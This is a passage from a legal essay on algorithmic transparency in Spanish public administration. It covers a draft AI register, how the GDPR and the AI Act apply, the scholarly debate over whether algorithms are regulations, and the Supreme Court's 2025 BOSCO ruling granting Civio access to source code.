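Under a new article 41 quater, every artificial intelligence system that a public body uses would go into a public register, with much the same content as the website list. A small council could use another administration's register by agreement, which is a sensible way to spare it the cost. The article would turn scattered local initiatives into a national duty. It has no deadline and no exception for police or security systems, and it doesn't make registration a condition of use.

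The clauses don't all cover the same systems. The notice and the website list apply to automated acts, including those of a program with written rules, while the register and the transparency principle apply to artificial intelligence, including systems that only advise an official. A program with written rules that only advises an official could fall outside all of them, at least if "artificial intelligence" means what it does in the AI Act. The household's program would appear on the website but perhaps not in the register.

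None of these clauses includes a sanction or a rule for public bodies to follow when a supplier claims a trade secret. The lack of a trade secret rule is more damaging, because an office could comply with the wording by publishing a vague description and citing the supplier's rights to withhold the rest. Requiring full disclosure to an auditor in such cases would have helped.

### Where European law already applies

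The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of the protections in the draft law. Under articles 13, 14 and 15, an organisation that takes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone must give that person meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

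Public bodies will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, and the authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards. Spain's royal decree requires the decision that authorises an automated act to include them, but Cerrillo i Martínez notes that this rule isn't part of the basic legislation that binds every administration. The 2025 draft law would help, although its transparency clauses don't include a right to have a person review the case.

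An office can't avoid article 22 just by having someone click "approve" on an automated decision. Cerrillo i Martínez cites guidance from European data protection authorities that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that the organisation should consider how often that person does so. He also cites the lawyer Antoni Roig, who thinks human intervention may become a formality and that a right to express one's view is of little use without a clear explanation of the decision.

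The AI Act sets duties according to a system's risk. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the organisations that use them, such as councils or ministries, rather than the public directly. Under article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. This duty is wider than the draft law's notice requirement because it includes systems that only advise. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect of most such systems on fundamental rights, and article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 50 sets other disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico cite it as article 52, its number in an earlier draft of the Act.

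Annex III includes systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If Spain passed the draft now, offices would have few compulsory AI Act assessments to publish for another year. Article 86 also depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before then.

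### What lawmakers have taken up

There is no evidence so far that national lawmakers have adopted any of the clauses. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) describes a government bill that names Spain's supervisors under the AI Act, sets penalties and adds provisions to encourage the use of AI in national public bodies. Penalties for breaking the AI Act would not automatically apply to an office that failed to keep the website list required by the draft, and encouraging public bodies to use AI is a different aim from making them answerable for how they use it.

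Some regions have moved further. Galicia passed a law on artificial intelligence on 2 April 2025, and Cerrillo Martínez cites its article 23 as an example of access to information about algorithms on request. The Galician law can hardly have borrowed from the 2025 draft, which was still in preparation that month. The Comunidad de Madrid has drafted a bill that includes a register of artificial intelligence systems, human supervision and stronger guarantees for automated decisions. These measures closely resemble those in the 2025 draft, but registers were already a familiar idea, and Madrid's drafters could have found it in many other places.

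## How later scholars and the Supreme Court took up the question

### Who cites the 2019 article

Other scholars who cite Cerrillo's article on black boxes usually do so only once or twice, for a single point. It is easy to confuse with another article he published in 2019 in issue 50 of the *Revista General de Derecho Administrativo*, on artificial intelligence and the concepts of administrative law.

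Capdeferro Villagrasa (2020), in *La inteligencia artificial del sector público*, distinguishes the two by labelling the black-box article "2019b". He cites it on smart governance and again on simple algorithms, which strictly follow a programmer's explicit instructions. He writes that an adequate account of the requirements given to the programmers might make these algorithms transparent enough, and cites Cerrillo's article as one of two sources. This looks doubtful in the case of the invented household, because the requirement was "up to 12,000 euros" and the mistake was in the code. Capdeferro wrote the piece as part of a research project that Cerrillo co-directed, so his citations are weak evidence that the article was read more widely.

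Vestri (2021) cites page 17 of Cerrillo's article to support one sentence about the opacity of algorithms and the image of the black box in *La inteligencia artificial ante el desafío de la transparencia algorítmica*, which is about thirty pages long. Gutiérrez David lists both of Cerrillo's 2019 articles in her references.

One citation could refer to either of two articles. An article on the duty to give reasons, which notin.es (2021) reposted from a legal blog, cites "Cerrillo, 2019, p. 14" for the point that people must know a program's criteria to tell whether it discriminates. The reposted article has no reference list, and both possible sources probably have a page 14. The black-box article starts on page 13, and the other journal appears to number each article from page 1.

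Even Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico use the article sparingly. They cite it for the proposal to restore the 1992 duty to publicise programs, but for the causes of opacity they cite a chapter Cerrillo i Martínez published in 2021. Most of these writers cite the article as a convenient reference for the black-box problem, and there is little sign that it changed anyone's argument.

### Should a program count as a regulation?

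Andrés Boix Palop, an administrative lawyer at the University of Valencia, wanted something stronger than transparency duties. His 2020 article, *Los algoritmos son reglamentos* ("Algorithms are regulations"), argues for the claim in its title. In Spain, a regulation is a binding general rule made by the executive that ranks below a statute. A regulation would normally set the income ceiling in the invented aid scheme.

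Regulations determine in advance how public bodies will act, and Boix Palop argues that a program that decides applications does the same, because once it is running, it treats every household with the same details in the same way. He concludes that people need the same guarantees against the program as against a regulation, including publication, transparency and a chance to participate. He limits the thesis to algorithms that public bodies use to take decisions or as essential support for them, so a chatbot that gives opening hours would not be covered. Vestri summarises both the argument and the replies to it.

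This would go well beyond a duty to disclose. The public could comment on a program before it affected anyone, and the office would have to publish it without waiting for a request. People could also challenge the program itself. Spanish courts can annul a regulation for everyone, so if "less than 12,000" were legally a rule, a court could strike it down rather than only correct one household's refusal.

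Programmers correct software constantly, and a full consultation for each correction would delay the repair of mistakes like this one. The thesis would therefore need a way to distinguish a change in the rule from routine maintenance.

Luis Arroyo Jiménez replied in February 2020 that something isn't a regulation just because it functions as one. On his view, an instrument that guides future decisions is not a regulation if it does so through specific determinations, or if it does not take a form of rule that the legal system recognises. The point about form has some value, since people need to know where to look for the law. But it doesn't really address Boix Palop's complaint that offices can make rules in code without going through the recognised forms.

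Alejandro Huergo Lora objects that "algorithm" covers too many things for a single legal treatment, and that lawyers stretch old categories when they apply them to software. According to Vestri, he sums up his position as "algorithms are algorithms". He develops the point in *El uso de algoritmos y su impacto en los datos personales* with everyday examples, such as the software Spaniards use for their tax returns and a spreadsheet an official uses to calculate interest on compensation for expropriated land. These programs translate a legal rule so that people can apply it more easily. They don't replace the rule, and an official needs no special authority to make a spreadsheet. If the program gets the rule wrong, the result is unlawful, because only the rule has legal force.

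On this view, existing law already protects the household, because the regulation entitles it to the aid and the program's answer has no legal force. Treating the program as a regulation might even give a typing error more legal force than it should have.

Huergo Lora accepts that practice can differ. Superiors may require officials to use a program even when it has no field for a legally relevant fact. Convenience also discourages officials from checking the result, so the algorithm often prevails over the law. He concludes that the problem in such cases is getting the rule applied despite the program's error, not obtaining the code. But somebody has to discover the error first, and an official who trusts the program is unlikely to do so.

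One of his examples arguably supports the opposing view. Newly qualified doctors in Spain choose their specialist training posts in order of their exam scores. In 2020 a ministerial order replaced the option of choosing in person with an online list of preferences, which a program would match to the posts. Posts would still go in order of score, but doctors could no longer see which ones were left when their turn came, or let others go first so that they could choose alongside a partner. The Supreme Court suspended the change and in April 2021 annulled the order, mainly because a ministerial order was the wrong rank of rule for it. The move to a program had changed what doctors could do, and they could challenge it because the ministry had issued a formal order, which the court could not have annulled if programmers had made a similar change in code alone.

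Italian judges took a position between the two. In a case about teachers' transfers, the education ministry argued that its algorithm was only the mathematical version of the applicable rules, which is close to Huergo Lora's argument about translation. In December 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies may use such programs and said they could be efficient and neutral. But, as Vestri reports, it required that the model and its criteria be fully known in advance and that the responsible body be able to check the program's logic and results. It also refused to let suppliers rely on confidentiality. These requirements provide much of what Boix Palop wants, though not public participation, and judges can impose them without deciding whether a program is a regulation.

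Vestri prefers to treat an algorithm's output as a preparatory step towards an official's decision. This approach is reasonable when the official really does decide, but less convincing when the official only confirms the program's answer. It could also make a faulty program harder to challenge, because Spanish law generally lets people challenge final decisions but not the steps that prepare them.

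Huergo Lora's argument about translation covers only programs that apply existing rules. He puts predictive algorithms, which learn from data, in a separate category because they have no legal rule to translate. He also points out that some of their mistakes are almost impossible to detect. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a model's prediction, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid it. A public body that refuses help based on a prediction could have the same problem.

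Gutiérrez David doubts that lawyers can reliably separate the two categories in practice. She cites a 2016 case from Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, about a program that set how much public aid vulnerable people received. The court never specified whether the program just mechanised the procedure or used machine learning. This is a serious problem for any regime that depends on the distinction, because an applicant may need access to the program to find out which rules govern it.

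### The BOSCO case

BOSCO is a program that checks whether people qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for consumers the law classes as vulnerable. The Ministry for Ecological Transition owns the program, and designated electricity companies use it to check applications. The company that tells a household it doesn't qualify may therefore be unable to explain the result, because it did not write the program.

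The dispute was about what the program contained, since its existence had always been public. Capdeferro Villagrasa cites the program as one of the exceptional cases in which a published legal rule disclosed that an algorithm existed.

Civio, a Madrid foundation that investigates public bodies and campaigns for transparency, believed that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. According to Capdeferro, Civio detected faults without seeing the code. This partly fits Huergo Lora's view that access to code is not the main problem, but checks made without the code can miss conditions that affect people who never complained.

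The ministry refused to release the code, and the state transparency council agreed with it on that point. According to Bonnet Parejo (2025), in *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*, the ministry argued that the code was not public information and that releasing it would infringe intellectual property and put the systems' security at risk. Civio went to court in 2019.

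A central administrative court in Madrid dismissed the case in December 2021, and the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears appeals in such cases, dismissed the appeal on 30 April 2024. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso gave his comment on the case a title that translates roughly as "third time unlucky too" and called the courts' approach a bad path.

The second defeat, in which a section of the Audiencia Nacional let the refusal in the BOSCO case stand, is a little surprising given the same section's decision in June 2020. That case concerned a request for information from the port authority of A Coruña, which had cited the security of critical infrastructure. Vestri quotes the court's view that a connection with such infrastructure was not enough; the authority had to explain, at least briefly, why the details in question could endanger public security.

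The Supreme Court reversed that result in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* of 11 September 2025. It held that Civio has a right to BOSCO's source code, so that Civio can learn what operations the program performs and check whether they comply with the rules on the discount.

The court reached this result by weighing the interests on each side. Under the 2013 transparency act, even when an exception applies, a public body has to consider how much harm disclosure would do and whether the interest in access is stronger. Here the interest in access was strong because an error in BOSCO could deprive poor people of a discount the law gives them.

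**Intellectual property.** The ministry owned the program, so no outside supplier risked losing a trade secret to a competitor, and letting Civio inspect the code would not transfer the copyright. Bonnet Parejo reports that the court required real and specific harm before this exception could justify a refusal. She attributes the judgment to the wrong section of the court and cites the wrong paragraph of the act for intellectual property, so her account needs some caution, but on this point it is consistent with the result.

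Civio (2025) had argued that publishing code can make a program safer, because outsiders find weaknesses and the owner can correct them. It gave the example of Radar Covid, the government's contact-tracing app during the pandemic, which the judgment also mentions. But attackers can read published code too, and finding a weakness helps only if someone repairs it. Still, BOSCO checks applications against published legal conditions, and GAIP's answer in the exam-board case, to restrict access to the computers, would work here too.

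On personal data, Civio also argued that it could read the program without seeing any applicant's records, and says the court agreed. Civio quotes the court as saying that European legislation "rules out the concealment of source code as a general principle".

There is no evidence so far that the judges relied on Cerrillo's article or Boix Palop's. Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, has since written about the subject in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*. He refers to access to public information as a constitutional right, which is a reason to read the exceptions narrowly. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed over the code since the ruling, or what Civio found if it did.

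### How far the ruling reaches

Civio says the ruling applies to any algorithm. This reading is probably too broad, because the outcome depended on weighing interests and the facts were unusually favourable to access. The ministry owned the software, the conditions for the discount were already public, and applicants could gain little by studying the code. A program that selects tax returns for inspection would be a harder case. Capdeferro thinks such programs clearly fall within the exception for the prevention and investigation of offences.

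Software that belongs to a supplier would also be harder to disclose. Vestri explains that when a company develops a program for a public body, Spain's public contracts law transfers the intellectual property to that body unless the contract provides otherwise. But public bodies more often buy an existing product and have it adapted, and then the law allows but does not require them to ask for a transfer. Vestri would write the transfer into every tender and exclude companies that refuse. He also suggests a compromise in which the company keeps its general system confidential and the public body receives the rights to the part adapted for it. This could work if the rules that decide a person's case are in the adapted part, but if they are in the general system, they would stay confidential.

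The judgment supports the part of Cerrillo's 2019 proposal that would give citizens access to the contents of algorithms. It is hard to reconcile with the claim, for which Capdeferro cites him, that a description of the requirements is enough for simple algorithms. BOSCO follows written instructions, and the court still thought Civio should be able to see the code, even though the regulations already described the requirements.

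The ruling doesn't restore the duty to publicise programs before their use or create a body to supervise them, both of which Cerrillo had proposed. The court also didn't find that BOSCO was wrongly refusing people.

The court also did not go nearly as far as Boix Palop's thesis. It treated the code as information that a person can request, not as a rule that the ministry should have published before using it. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) welcomes the judgment for rejecting the usual excuses for secrecy, and argues that algorithms should meet the same standards of transparency as regulations because they also determine decisions in advance. The BOSCO case supports that position well, because Civio spent about six years in court to see how a program applied public rules. Under Boix Palop's approach, the ministry would have had to publish the program at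 the start.

The hardest question the ruling leaves open is access to models learned from data. Menéndez González (2025), in *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, considers whether BOSCO counts as artificial intelligence. Under the EU's AI Act it probably doesn't, because the act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The right of access doesn't depend on this classification, so Civio could win either way, but whether a system is artificial intelligence affects what a successful request would reveal.

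The court wanted Civio to be able to compare the program with the rules it must apply. With BOSCO, a reader can look in the code for the instruction that matches a condition in the regulations. A model trained on data may have no such instruction, so a request would have to cover the model itself. A Spanish court would then have to decide whether the right of access extends that far. Gutiérrez David reports that the Dutch Supreme Court has recognised access to source code or the underlying model, which would be a useful precedent.

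Bonnet Parejo says that the Spanish court's idea of public information includes training data and audit records as well as code. The court did not need to settle that point to decide the case, because BOSCO did not learn from data.

The argument about personal data is also weaker for learned models. Civio could separate BOSCO's rules from the applicants' records because people had written the rules independently of those records. But researchers have shown that some learned models reveal details of their training data. A public body could therefore object on privacy grounds to releasing the model itself, and the reasoning in BOSCO would not be enough to answer that objection.
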